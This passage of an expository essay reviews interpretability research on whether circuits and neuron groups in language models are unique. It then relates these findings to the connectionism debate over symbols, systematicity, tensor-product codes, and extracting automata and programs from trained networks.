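Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a path from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one late attention head to the output. This path scored 86.7%. When they barred the search from using any of these three edges, it found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%, but it did find good circuits when they split the task by the order of the names and searched for each half separately. In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

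The three-edge circuit is also a reason to be cautious about very small explanations. Its attention head receives nothing at the inputs that determine where it attends, so it can't be picking out a particular name. It may rely on something much cruder, such as the fact that one of the two names occurs twice.

### Different edges, same work?

Two circuits with different edges could still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model receives a series of random words, some of which then repeat, and must predict the word that followed them the first time. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. They sorted words into four frequency bands, added a control condition with a natural mixture of frequencies, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models,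 75 in all. Their method starts with the full model and removes each edge whose removal hardly changes the output.

Circuits for different word-frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But edges the method found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that internal states could also be swapped between bands. Repeated searches within a single band gave different edges too. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the method picks one of many equivalent circuits, and they call the apparent division of labour between bands "phantom specialization".

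A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task where a cue decides between copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and their method then detected this difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Their tests could have missed very small differences, or differences at particular positions in the text.

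Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports almost the opposite. He asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion, as they would have to if a company used circuits to document its system for a regulator. He listed published options for seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to replace removed edges and how to score a circuit, and ran 15,840 combinations of these options on GPT-2 small for the indirect object identification task. Of those combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

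The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still led to different conclusions about whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers.

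To see whether the circuits did the same work, Mahale checked whether they got the same examples right. His measure was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate we'd expect if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but chance alone would give 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and that phantom specialisation doesn't explain his results.

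The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their circuits differed so much in quality. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Circuits that can't do the task will naturally fail on different examples. He also used methods that score each edge separately, using gradients, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues had rejected such methods because the edges they select often don't connect. When they tried one at matched circuit sizes, it recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of their larger models, while the method they chose recovered 79% to 99%.

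Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. This is better evidence for his view, but it concerns the few examples that a circuit gets wrong. Two circuits could carry out the same steps and still make different errors, because each lacks different edges. But Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the words, using one method and one set of thresholds for each model, so their result doesn't show that circuits from different methods would be equivalent. It seems likely that good circuits for one task often perform the same computation, and that many defensible settings don't produce good circuits. Neither study settles this for large models, since the largest network in either has 1.4 billion parameters.

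### Every subset of twelve neurons

Some demonstrations concern a group of neurons instead of a circuit. The company Goodfire reported in 2026 that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much of such a group is necessary. He selected groups of 12 neurons in models smaller than Qwen3-32B, where he could try all 4,096 subsets.

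Yavuz's questions took two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify the character as Simba and then the killer as Scar. He copied the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is into a run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while copying 12 random neurons never did.

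Changing the answer seldom required the whole group. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's original preference for the right answer was slight (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

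Different subsets of neurons can each be *sufficient* to change an answer and still be parts of one larger mechanism. The effects of the neurons roughly added up, like the effort of twelve people pushing a car that six could move. Many different groups of six would be enough, but nobody would call each group a separate mechanism.

Yavuz also found a group of 12 neurons that passed the usual checks but apparently carried no information about which answer was right. In a model choosing between two possible capitals of a country, setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activity with their activity from *other* capital questions changed nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question.

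### Choosing between explanations

Simplicity, the most common tie-breaker, is useful for choosing between explanations that make the same predictions but a poor guide when their predictions differ. The count explanation of network A has one variable instead of two, but it can't predict the effect of swapping one unit. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit is about as small as a circuit can be, but it gets more than one example in eight wrong and may use a shortcut.

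Finer interventions are more reliable because they create situations where the explanations disagree. Swapping single units distinguished between the explanations of network A, and swapping in activity from similar questions showed which group carried no information about the city. The level of detail also matters when scoring circuits. Many studies keep *all* the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But finer interventions also put a network into states it may never reach by itself. It's debatable whether an explanation of normal behaviour has to cover what network A does when AND is on and OR is off.

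Another remedy is to require a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Using one search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every next token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% in the first group and 34% in the second. As with separately trained networks, circuits can probably differ less when more of the output has to be right.

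Prediction on new inputs is the hardest test to pass by accident. Sutter and colleagues found that a conversion fails on new names if it has merely memorised its training examples. Network A outputs yes when both inputs are 0.6, a case in which "how many inputs are on" has no clear answer. Describing A as checking whether the sum of its inputs lies between about 0.46 and 1.44 fits the truth table and correctly predicts this new case, because the sum is 1.2. The result of such a test also depends on which new inputs are chosen. Yavuz's groups had much the same effects on rephrasings of a question but far weaker effects on other questions, so testing only rephrasings would have made them seem more general than they are.

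### What this means for comparing networks

Suppose several algorithms pass the tests in each of two networks. The networks "share an algorithm" in a weak sense if at least one algorithm passes in both, and in a much stronger sense if exactly the same algorithms pass in both. The weak sense is often too easy to satisfy. Under whole-layer swaps, even networks A and B share the count algorithm. With unrestricted conversions, any two networks that meet Sutter and colleagues' conditions for a task share every algorithm that solves it, so we learn nothing about the networks from the fact that they share one.

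A claim about shared algorithms therefore has to specify which swaps and conversions it allows, preferably before anyone looks at the second network. Researchers can then choose an explanation using one network and test it on another, fitting only the details it leaves open, such as the frequencies in modular addition. An untrained network makes a good control, as in comparisons of geometry. Researchers should also test the most plausible rival explanations in both networks, because more than one can fit well, as the matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks showed.

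Claims that two networks *differ* also need a baseline. Two searches of a single GPT-2 can return circuits that share about 4% of their edges. If circuits from two separately trained networks overlap as little, even after the best matching of their components, the low overlap isn't evidence that training produced two mechanisms. The comparison needs several circuits from each network to test whether circuits from different networks differ more than circuits from the same one.

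## What is a symbolic description, and who thinks one is needed?

A three-bit flip-flop network has eight stable states, and input pulses move it from one to another. Whether a list of these states and moves is a symbolic description depends on the sense of "symbolic". The word has at least three senses, and people often switch between them when they argue about whether a network must contain symbols to be capable of thought or language.

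### Three senses of "symbolic"

- **Notation.** The theorist writes the description in symbols, such as words, numbers or equations.
- **Discrete variables.** The description uses variables with separate values, such as on and off, and rules that operate on them.
- **Classical symbols.** The network itself contains reusable parts that its processing responds to, as a classical computer responds to the expressions in its memory.

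Any description of a network is trivially symbolic in its notation, because it has to be written down. The equation h′ = tanh(2h + u) is as much a string of symbols as "remember the sign of the last large pulse". A digital computer that simulates a network also manipulates symbols, but Smolensky (1988) points out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that those symbols stand for the activities of units and the strengths of connections. A program can simulate NETtalk without a symbol for "vowel", though it needs a number for each of the network's 18,629 weights.

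A description in discrete variables tells us more because it can be wrong. We can describe network A as computing OR and AND, and answering yes when OR is on and AND is off. Swapping the units' values one at a time confirms this. But A does not contain classical symbols. The label "x AND y" has "x" and "y" as parts, but the unit with that label simply comes on when 9x + 9y ≥ 13, and no part of it stands for x.

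Fodor and Pylyshyn drew this distinction in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) by comparing two machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A", but the two nodes are only causally connected. Swapping the nodes' labels wouldn't affect how the network works, whereas changing the expressions on the tape changes what the other machine does.

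Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system Classical if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its representations have parts that are also representations, and what the whole represents depends on what the parts represent and how they fit together.
2. Its processing responds to this structure. The rule for P&Q, for example, works on any expression of that form, however complicated P and Q are.

They mean both conditions literally. The parts must correspond to physical structures in the system, and these structures must cause its behaviour. Spreading the representation of "A&B" over many units isn't enough, because although this gives the representation parts, none of them has to stand for A.

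A Classical system doesn't have to store its rules as explicit expressions or carry out one operation at a time. So finding that a network's units all work in parallel, or that it stores no explicit rules, isn't enough to show that it lacks Classical symbols.

### The argument from systematic abilities

Fodor and Pylyshyn think that human minds must be Classical, mainly because people who have one ability also have related ones, which they call systematicity. For example, no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily have such gaps, because one can learn any entry without learning the others.

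Their explanation is that the two sentences have the same parts, and each part contributes the same meaning to both. Ten names and five verbs make 500 sentences of this kind. Anyone who knows the 15 words and how to combine them can understand all 500. If each sentence were a separate item with no internal structure, there would be no reason for someone who understands one to understand the others.

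They argue that thoughts are systematic for the same reason. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must have the same parts. They expect most animal thinking to be systematic too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

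A network that breaks a thought down into features may still be unable to represent the reverse thought. Suppose it represents the thought that John loves the girl with three units: "John as lover", "loves" and "the girl as loved". The thought that the girl loves John requires two other units, "the girl as lover" and "John as loved", and having the first three doesn't guarantee that the network has these.

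*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) puts the conclusion as a dilemma. If a network only associates unstructured representations, it can't account for much of cognition. If it processes structured ones, it merely implements a Classical system, and we learn nothing new about cognition itself from it. The paper goes on to dispute this dilemma.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, one of which is that connectionists can train a network to be systematic. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that connectionists can also train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so being a network doesn't explain systematicity. Kenneth Aizawa and others answered that the same is true of symbolic programs, since a programmer could write a rule that accepts only John as a subject. Reusable parts make it easy for a system to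 be systematic but don't guarantee it.

David Chalmers objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if sound, would rule out systematicity in every network, including the brain. This objection seems less convincing because Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks can implement Classical systems. They claim that the symbols would then explain the systematicity.

I think the most interesting reply is that a network can combine representations without keeping them as separate parts. Smolensky proposed a way to do this in 1990, using what mathematicians call tensor products. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and use the same two vectors for the roles, with (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved. To put a person in a role, we multiply each number in the person's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives four numbers. We then add the results for the two people:

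$$\text{John loves Mary: } (1,1,1,1)+(1,-1,-1,1)=(2,0,0,2)$$
$$\text{Mary loves John: } (1,1,-1,-1)+(1,-1,1,-1)=(2,0,0,-2)$$

To find the lover, the next layer can add the first two numbers, add the last two, and halve both sums. This gives (1, 1), the vector for John, in the first case and (1, −1), the vector for Mary, in the second. Yet none of the four units stands for John in either case.

This code fails van Gelder's 1990 test for being like a sentence, because producing the whole doesn't also produce its parts. But John contributes the same vector in both roles, and a fixed set of weights can recover it. Chalmers showed that a network can process codes of this general kind correctly without first extracting the parts. The argument from systematicity is therefore a good reason to expect something reusable in a systematic network, but a weaker reason to expect parts that are physically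 present in every combination.

It is also uncertain how much systematicity there is to explain. Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that the claim of systematicity is either trivial or false once the term is carefully defined. Experiments are needed to determine how systematic trained networks are.

### Does implementation matter?

Fodor and Pylyshyn think that if a network implements a Classical system, the symbolic description is the psychological theory and the network description only explains how the brain runs that system. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agree that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but not that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. It would be irrelevant only if the symbolic level were autonomous, meaning that we could explain thinking without mentioning what runs the program, and they give several reasons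 to doubt that autonomy.

The first is speed. Neurons are slow enough that a mental process lasting under a second probably has room for only about 100 steps in sequence. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in that time, so they can't be repeatedly taking 1 from one number and adding it to the other, which would give the right answer but take a million steps. Even if the limit is 10 or 100 times higher, it still rules out many procedures that give the right answers.

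The effects of damage are another reason. If a network represents similar things by similar patterns, a damaged pattern may make it select a related item, such as the wrong fruit. Storing many copies of an arbitrary code for each word would not produce such errors. The errors of meaning in deep dyslexia, which Plaut and Shallice reproduced by damaging networks, may have a similar explanation.

Everyday reasoning is harder still for a purely symbolic account. In an example from Chater and Oaksford, we see Fred pass the window at nine and infer that he is about to buy his newspaper. We would not infer this on Christmas Day, or if someone were mugging him, or if he were already reading *The Times*. A symbolic rule would have to allow for every such exception, and the exceptions are endless. Networks can acquire some defaults without being trained on them. If a network learns that chimpanzees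 like onions, and its pattern for gorillas is similar, it will tend to predict that gorillas like onions too, unless it learns otherwise. Chater and Oaksford call this a toy example and admit that such models were at an early stage.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had answered some of these points by saying that continuously varying quantities in the underlying machinery could decide which symbolic rule applies. Chater and Oaksford argue that this gives up the autonomy of the symbolic level, since the rules alone no longer let us predict what the system will do. Their examples show that a symbolic description can leave out things psychologists want to explain, but not that the description is false.

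The same is true when we compare trained networks. The rule "add the numbers modulo 59" describes both Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and their pizza networks, but we can't tell from it that the two kinds fail differently when damaged.

### Rules as approximations

Smolensky disagrees with the implementation view. When a computer runs a program, we can predict its results exactly from the program and ignore the circuits. He thinks most skilled thinking has no such exact symbolic program. In the networks he has in mind, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit represents some finer feature. Exact laws govern the units, but we can usually only approximate how whole patterns affect one another.

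He makes an exception for people who consciously follow instructions, such as beginners in physics who work through the rules they have learned. A symbolic program can describe what they do quite accurately, even if a network carries it out. For an expert's intuition or a native speaker's fluent use of language, he thinks symbolic rules are only approximations, though often good ones. He compares them to classical mechanics and the numerical laws to quantum mechanics. Part of the theorist's job is to work out when the rules hold and why.

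The one-bit memory from the discussion of recurrent networks is much simpler than anything Smolensky had in mind, but it shows how such an approximation can break down. We might describe the memory with the rule "switch to the positive state only if a positive pulse is larger than about 1.9", which is correct for a single pulse that arrives when the activity has settled at −0.96. But the rule fails for two pulses of 1.5 in a row, which take the activity from −0.96 to −0.39 and then to 0.61, after which it settles at +0.96. If two steps without input separate the same pulses, the memory stays negative and the rule works, while the equation predicts the results in both cases.

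Smolensky's example is the past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". If a child had stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", losing it would be surprising. In a network, the connections that produce "went" may work only while most of the verbs it has learned are irregular. As it learns more regular verbs, the connections that produce "-ed" become stronger and interfere with "went", until further training corrects the error.

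Researchers disagree about whether the network behind this example, by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, is a good model of how children learn. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that it generalised poorly to some new regular verbs. Smolensky also presented his view as a hypothesis, and he expected that a serious assessment would take at least a decade.

### One theory for many procedures

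A rule can describe what a network does even if the network doesn't contain the rule. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (Clark, 1990) discusses this in terms of competence theories, which describe the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. Such a theory can specify much more than which answers are right. It identifies a class of procedures that share important properties, but not a particular algorithm.

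A competence theory is a useful way to think about networks trained from different seeds, since it doesn't have to describe every step in any one network. The sum of cosines, for example, covers networks that add with different frequencies but excludes a network that looks up every answer in a table.

Clark contrasts a classical view of how the theory relates to what happens inside the system with two connectionist ones. He says classical cognitive scientists expect the system to use explicit or tacit knowledge of the theory. On the "Newtonian" account, which he attributes to Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network does not produce that behaviour by using knowledge of the theory. On the "rogue" account, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them contains that knowledge. A fluent speller who also remembers "i before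 e, except after c" might be an everyday example of the rogue account.

These accounts could be hard to tell apart while the system is working normally, but damaging it might help distinguish them. If the rogue account is right, it might be possible to remove the part that contains the rules and leave the other part working, whereas on the Newtonian account there is no such part.

A competence theory is an idealisation, so a failure to follow it doesn't always count against it. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and doubted that the ability to embed clauses without limit is essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people may know the rules but run out of memory. They noted that we easily understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also embeds clauses inside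 clauses. The reply is fair, but a theorist who can blame every failure on limited resources needs independent evidence about those resources.

### Soft laws and programs without steps

Terence Horgan and John Tienson take a position between Smolensky's and the classical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that networks have representations that help explain behaviour, but deny that these representations follow strict rules like the steps of a program. They think the regularities are "soft laws", which hold only approximately or by degrees.

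Aizawa objected in 1994 that one can always construct strict rules that fit a network exactly, given a description of what its states represent. A crude way is to list every state and the state that follows it, so that each exception to a soft law becomes another line in the list. Marcello Guarini replied in 2001 that such constructions are irrelevant if we mean rule-following in a sense useful for modelling cognition.

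Guarini seems right. A set of rules that we can construct for any network doesn't tell us how one network differs from another. Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted conversions have the same problem, because we could use them to find almost any algorithm in a network. A useful set of rules should be shorter than the list of cases it covers and should predict cases that we didn't use to write it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Roth defended a different use of programs in 2005, arguing that it can make sense to explain a network by a program even if we can't find a sequence of steps in time that matches it. Network A is a mild example. A written program has to list either OR or AND first, but the network computes both at once, so the order of those lines doesn't correspond to anything in the network.

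Roth's claim also covers networks in which we can't pick out the steps. The program might then explain the network as a competence theory does, by showing what the network's answers have in common. But we couldn't use interchange interventions to test the program's intermediate variables, because we wouldn't know which activity to swap. If an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate results, showing that such a program fits two networks doesn't show that they share an algorithm.

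There is also a dispute about whether symbolic representations explain anything in a network. William Ramsey argued in 1997 that we may attribute them to networks, but that they play no part in a legitimate explanation of what the networks do. Daniel Haybron replied that even networks that don't implement a classical system can have representations that explain their behaviour. Interventions on a particular network can settle at least part of the dispute for that network.

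### What discrete variables add

Clusters are the easiest of the shared structures to turn into discrete variables. We can replace a point's exact position with the name of its cluster and write a rule such as "if the activity is in the vowel cluster, produce a vowel sound". The rule leaves out positions within the cluster but applies to any network that has the cluster. Mehrer and colleagues found that networks agree better on categories than on individual images, so when we compare networks, a rule that applies to more of them is often worth the lost detail.

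Shea calls clusters a syntax, although they don't have to combine with one another. He requires a syntax to correspond to causal processes in the system. We may use facts about the outside world to find the right clusters, but we must also be able to identify them by properties inside the system. He thinks theories of syntax and of meaning have to develop together in networks. He says we can't always identify the syntax first and then ask what it represents, as we might with a computer.

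Shea also says that his approach doesn't suggest that such networks are fully compositional. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn mention a distinction between theories that posit symbols and theories that posit symbol *systems*. Shea's clusters can be symbols in the modest sense of discrete states that represent something and affect the output. They don't have to combine into larger representations, as the states of a symbol system do.

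NETtalk's clusters are nested, but they aren't built by combining parts. The clusters for particular vowel letters are subsets of the cluster of all vowels, as spaniels are a subset of dogs. In contrast, the word "John" is a *part* of "John loves the girl" and can be reused in other sentences. NETtalk's input code doesn't have reusable letters either, because an "a" in the middle position and an "a" in the next position activate different units.

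A table of distances is symbolic only in its notation until somebody adds variables and rules. The distances in network A show that 01 and 10 share a hidden state and that 00 and 11 are far apart, but not which state leads to yes. We need the variables OR and AND, and the rule for combining them, to identify that state. But the distances contain information that the names of the states leave out. If damage pushes a pattern towards its neighbours, the distances can suggest which mistake is most likely.

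With circular codes, the inputs are already discrete. A network that adds modulo 7, for example, receives only the numbers from 0 to 6. The discrete rule "add and keep the remainder" gives every correct answer but does not describe how the network computes it. McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets come closer to doing so, because they explain how several circles together can identify one answer. The cosines also give the scores of the wrong answers, so they predict which wrong answer the network is most likely to give if there is noise.

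Circular codes also reuse their representations of numbers. In the transformers, the same points on the circles stand for 3 whether it is the first or second number, partly because the design uses the same input weights in both positions. One procedure can therefore handle every pair. But the result of the addition need not contain the two numbers as parts. In a clock, 3 + 6 and 1 + 1 lead to the same point, so nobody could recover the original numbers from it.

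Fixed points give the most natural list of discrete states. For the three-bit flip-flop, eight states and the moves between them predict what the network will remember after any series of large, well-separated pulses. Each state has three parts, one for each bit. But the eight stable points alone don't show that the network has a common code for "positive" that it can use for any bit. Without such a code, "first bit positive" and "second bit positive" are as separate as "John as lover" and "John as loved".

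For the running total in context-dependent integration, we would have to choose the states ourselves. We could divide its line into 10 states or 100, and more states would give more accurate predictions, but the network's activity doesn't change abruptly at the boundaries.

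## What have searches for symbolic structure in networks found?

Researchers have reduced trained networks to machines with a few states, replaced their encodings with sums of reusable parts, translated them into computer programs, and swapped candidate variables between runs. All these methods work well on some small, clearly defined tasks. They do worse when a network computes with continuous quantities or has learned from ordinary sentences. The variables they find are often graded or appear in only some architectures.

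### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. The machine accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts those strings and no others.

One example is parity, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Its automaton needs two states and starts in Even:

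| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | no |
| Odd | Odd | Even | yes |

On the string 1101, the machine goes to Odd, then to Even, stays there, and ends in Odd, so it accepts.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted such machines from recurrent networks with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a language from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the language contains a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails.

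For parity, L* needs only five membership queries before it can propose an automaton. The answer for the empty string is no, which gives L* its first state. The answer for 0 is also no, so 0 can lead back to that state. The answer for 1 is yes, so 1 must lead to a new state. The answer for 10 is yes and the answer for 11 is no, so 0 stays in the new state and 1 returns to the first. Both states now have a move for each symbol, and L* proposes the machine in the table.

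Membership queries are easy to answer for a trained network, because one can run it on the string. An equivalence query is harder, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximated it by building a second automaton, which divides the network's state space into regions and treats each region as one state. They compared this automaton with the one L* proposed, and when the two disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it to see which was wrong. If L*'s automaton was wrong, they gave L* the string as a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, they split one and compared again. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out, but agreement doesn't prove that either matches the network on every string.

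The method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages. Recognizing one of these, the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, takes two parity machines running side by side. Weiss and colleagues then trained networks on 54 randomly generated languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. For 36 of these, the last automaton extracted recognized exactly the target language. For the others, it usually agreed with its network on more than 99% of test strings.

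The method also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction showed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues often found such errors. The proposed automaton for this network grew to 134 states but never described it well, and they think the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton.

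We learn little about a network's mechanism by extracting the right automaton from it, because every exact recogniser of a regular language has the same smallest automaton. Two strings belong to the same group if they get the same answer whenever the same symbols, or none, are added to the end of both. For parity, 1 belongs with 111 but not with 11. These groups depend only on the language. An automaton for the language must keep strings from different groups in different states, and the smallest one has one state per group. Two smallest automata can therefore differ only in the names of their states.

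Suppose one network stores a single bit and flips it at every 1, while another counts the 1s modulo 4 and accepts when the count is 1 or 3. The second network has four states, but counts of 0 and 2 give the same answer whatever input follows, as do counts of 1 and 3, so both networks reduce to the parity machine. As with networks A and B on XOR, swapping their entire states between runs wouldn't reveal the difference.

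An automaton is symbolic in that it has discrete states and rules, but it may describe only the function a network computes. Weiss and colleagues generally trained one network per language, and a second would have added nothing where both recognised the language exactly. Comparing networks is more informative when they are imperfect. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks of different designs on balanced parentheses, which is not a regular language because no finite set of states can track unlimited nesting. From both networks, L* extracted a series of automata that handled deeper and deeper nesting. For one network, the extraction then found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although that network had made no errors on about 44,700 training strings.

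### Sums of fillers and roles

Smolensky designed his code for "John loves Mary" by hand, combining each person's vector with a vector for the role of lover or loved. He later joined Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen and colleagues to test whether trained networks develop such codes. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), they trained recurrent networks on sequences of one to six digits. An encoder compressed each sequence into one vector, and a decoder had to reproduce the sequence from it.

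In Smolensky's terms, each digit is a filler and its position is a role. McCoy and colleagues searched for a vector f for each digit, a vector r for each role, and a matrix M that together best reproduced the encoder's output. For the sequence 5, 2, 4, this means

$$E(5,2,4)\approx M\,(f_5\otimes r_1+f_2\otimes r_2+f_4\otimes r_3),$$

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. They then replaced the encoder with this sum and, without any further training, counted how often the original decoder still gave the right output.

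They tried six sets of roles. In the first five, a digit's role was its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, its two neighbours, or its place in a tree. In the sixth, every digit had the same role r, so the sum for 5, 2, 4 is (f₅ + f₂ + f₄) ⊗ r, which is also the sum for 4, 2, 5. This code is a "bag of words" because it records the digits in a sequence but not their order.

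The best roles depended on the task. The table gives the share of sequences the decoder still got right, averaged over five seeds, for networks that read and wrote in one direction.

| Task | From the left | From the right | From both ends | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
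| Sort it | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

Counting from both ends should fit at least as well as counting from one, because it allows 21 roles instead of six for sequences of up to six digits. The fit is still impressive, because ten digits and 21 roles make only 210 combinations, and sums of these approximate the encodings of more than a million possible sequences. The networks that learned to sort had apparently discarded most of the original order, which doesn't affect the sorted result.

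Which roles fitted also depended on the network's architecture. Only the tree roles fitted networks built around trees. None of the six sets of roles fitted networks that worked in both directions, perhaps because those networks had copied only 83% of sequences correctly. When McCoy and colleagues combined different encoders and decoders, the decoder had more influence on which roles fitted.

They also examined four sentence encoders from 2013 to 2017. They trained classifiers on each one's encodings and checked whether the classifiers gave the same answers when a sum replaced the encoding. On three tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, a bag of words did about as well as any other set of roles. On the fourth, judging whether one sentence follows from another, other roles sometimes did better. For SPINN, for example, answers matched in 76% of cases with tree roles and 58%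 with a bag of words. For Skip-thought, answers matched in no more than 37% of cases with any set of roles.

Tests on pairs of similar sentences showed that the encoders had some sensitivity to word order, whereas a pure bag of words would encode "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" identically. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training tasks didn't require much more than this. Other researchers had already built a model that ignored word order and still did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. These encoders are old, and the results don't show how current language models encode sentences.

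This test is relevant to classical symbols because a digit contributes to the encoding in a regular way wherever it appears, and the decoder can use the result. But the digit's vector isn't physically present as a separate part, so the sums don't meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions as they meant them. The test also compares networks trained from different seeds. For copying, the average over five networks was above 99%, so each must have scored above 95%. The networks shared a scheme of roles, but McCoy and colleagues did not test whether the sums fitted to one network would work with another's decoder.

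### Programs recovered from networks

An automaton with thousands of states may have a short description. Someone adding two long binary numbers, for example, needs to remember only the carry. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that tries to find such descriptions automatically and write them as Python programs.

MIPS first looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights by relabelling, which leaves the function unchanged. It checks whether the hidden states form a few tight clusters, which could represent bits, or lie on a regular grid, which could represent whole numbers. For instance, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so they could represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, MIPS lists how each state leads to the next and searches for a short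 formula that gives the same results.

For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the output digit and the carry. If c and d are the next two digits to add and b is the carry, the program it found computes

$$\text{output}=b\oplus c\oplus d,\qquad \text{new carry}=1\ \text{if}\ b+c+d>1,$$

where ⊕ is exclusive-or. This is the schoolbook method in base 2. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), the program starts from the right and gets 0 carry 1, then 0 carry 1, and then 1, which makes 100, or 4.

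MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that had to guess each program from example inputs and outputs, solved 30, but it failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS's success rate applies only to tasks that suit recurrent networks, because Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly.

| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | all bits so far, last two, last three | last four |
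| Addition of two numbers | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
| Short-term memory | sum of the last two to seven numbers, number one to five steps back | |
| Comparison over the whole sequence | | minimum, maximum, most frequent number |

Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons MIPS failed. Sometimes the states were nearly discrete, but noise or curvature made a few entries in the list of moves wrong, and no simple formula fitted them. In other cases, the network used a continuous quantity where MIPS expected separate values, which is why MIPS failed to find a program for reporting the most frequent number.

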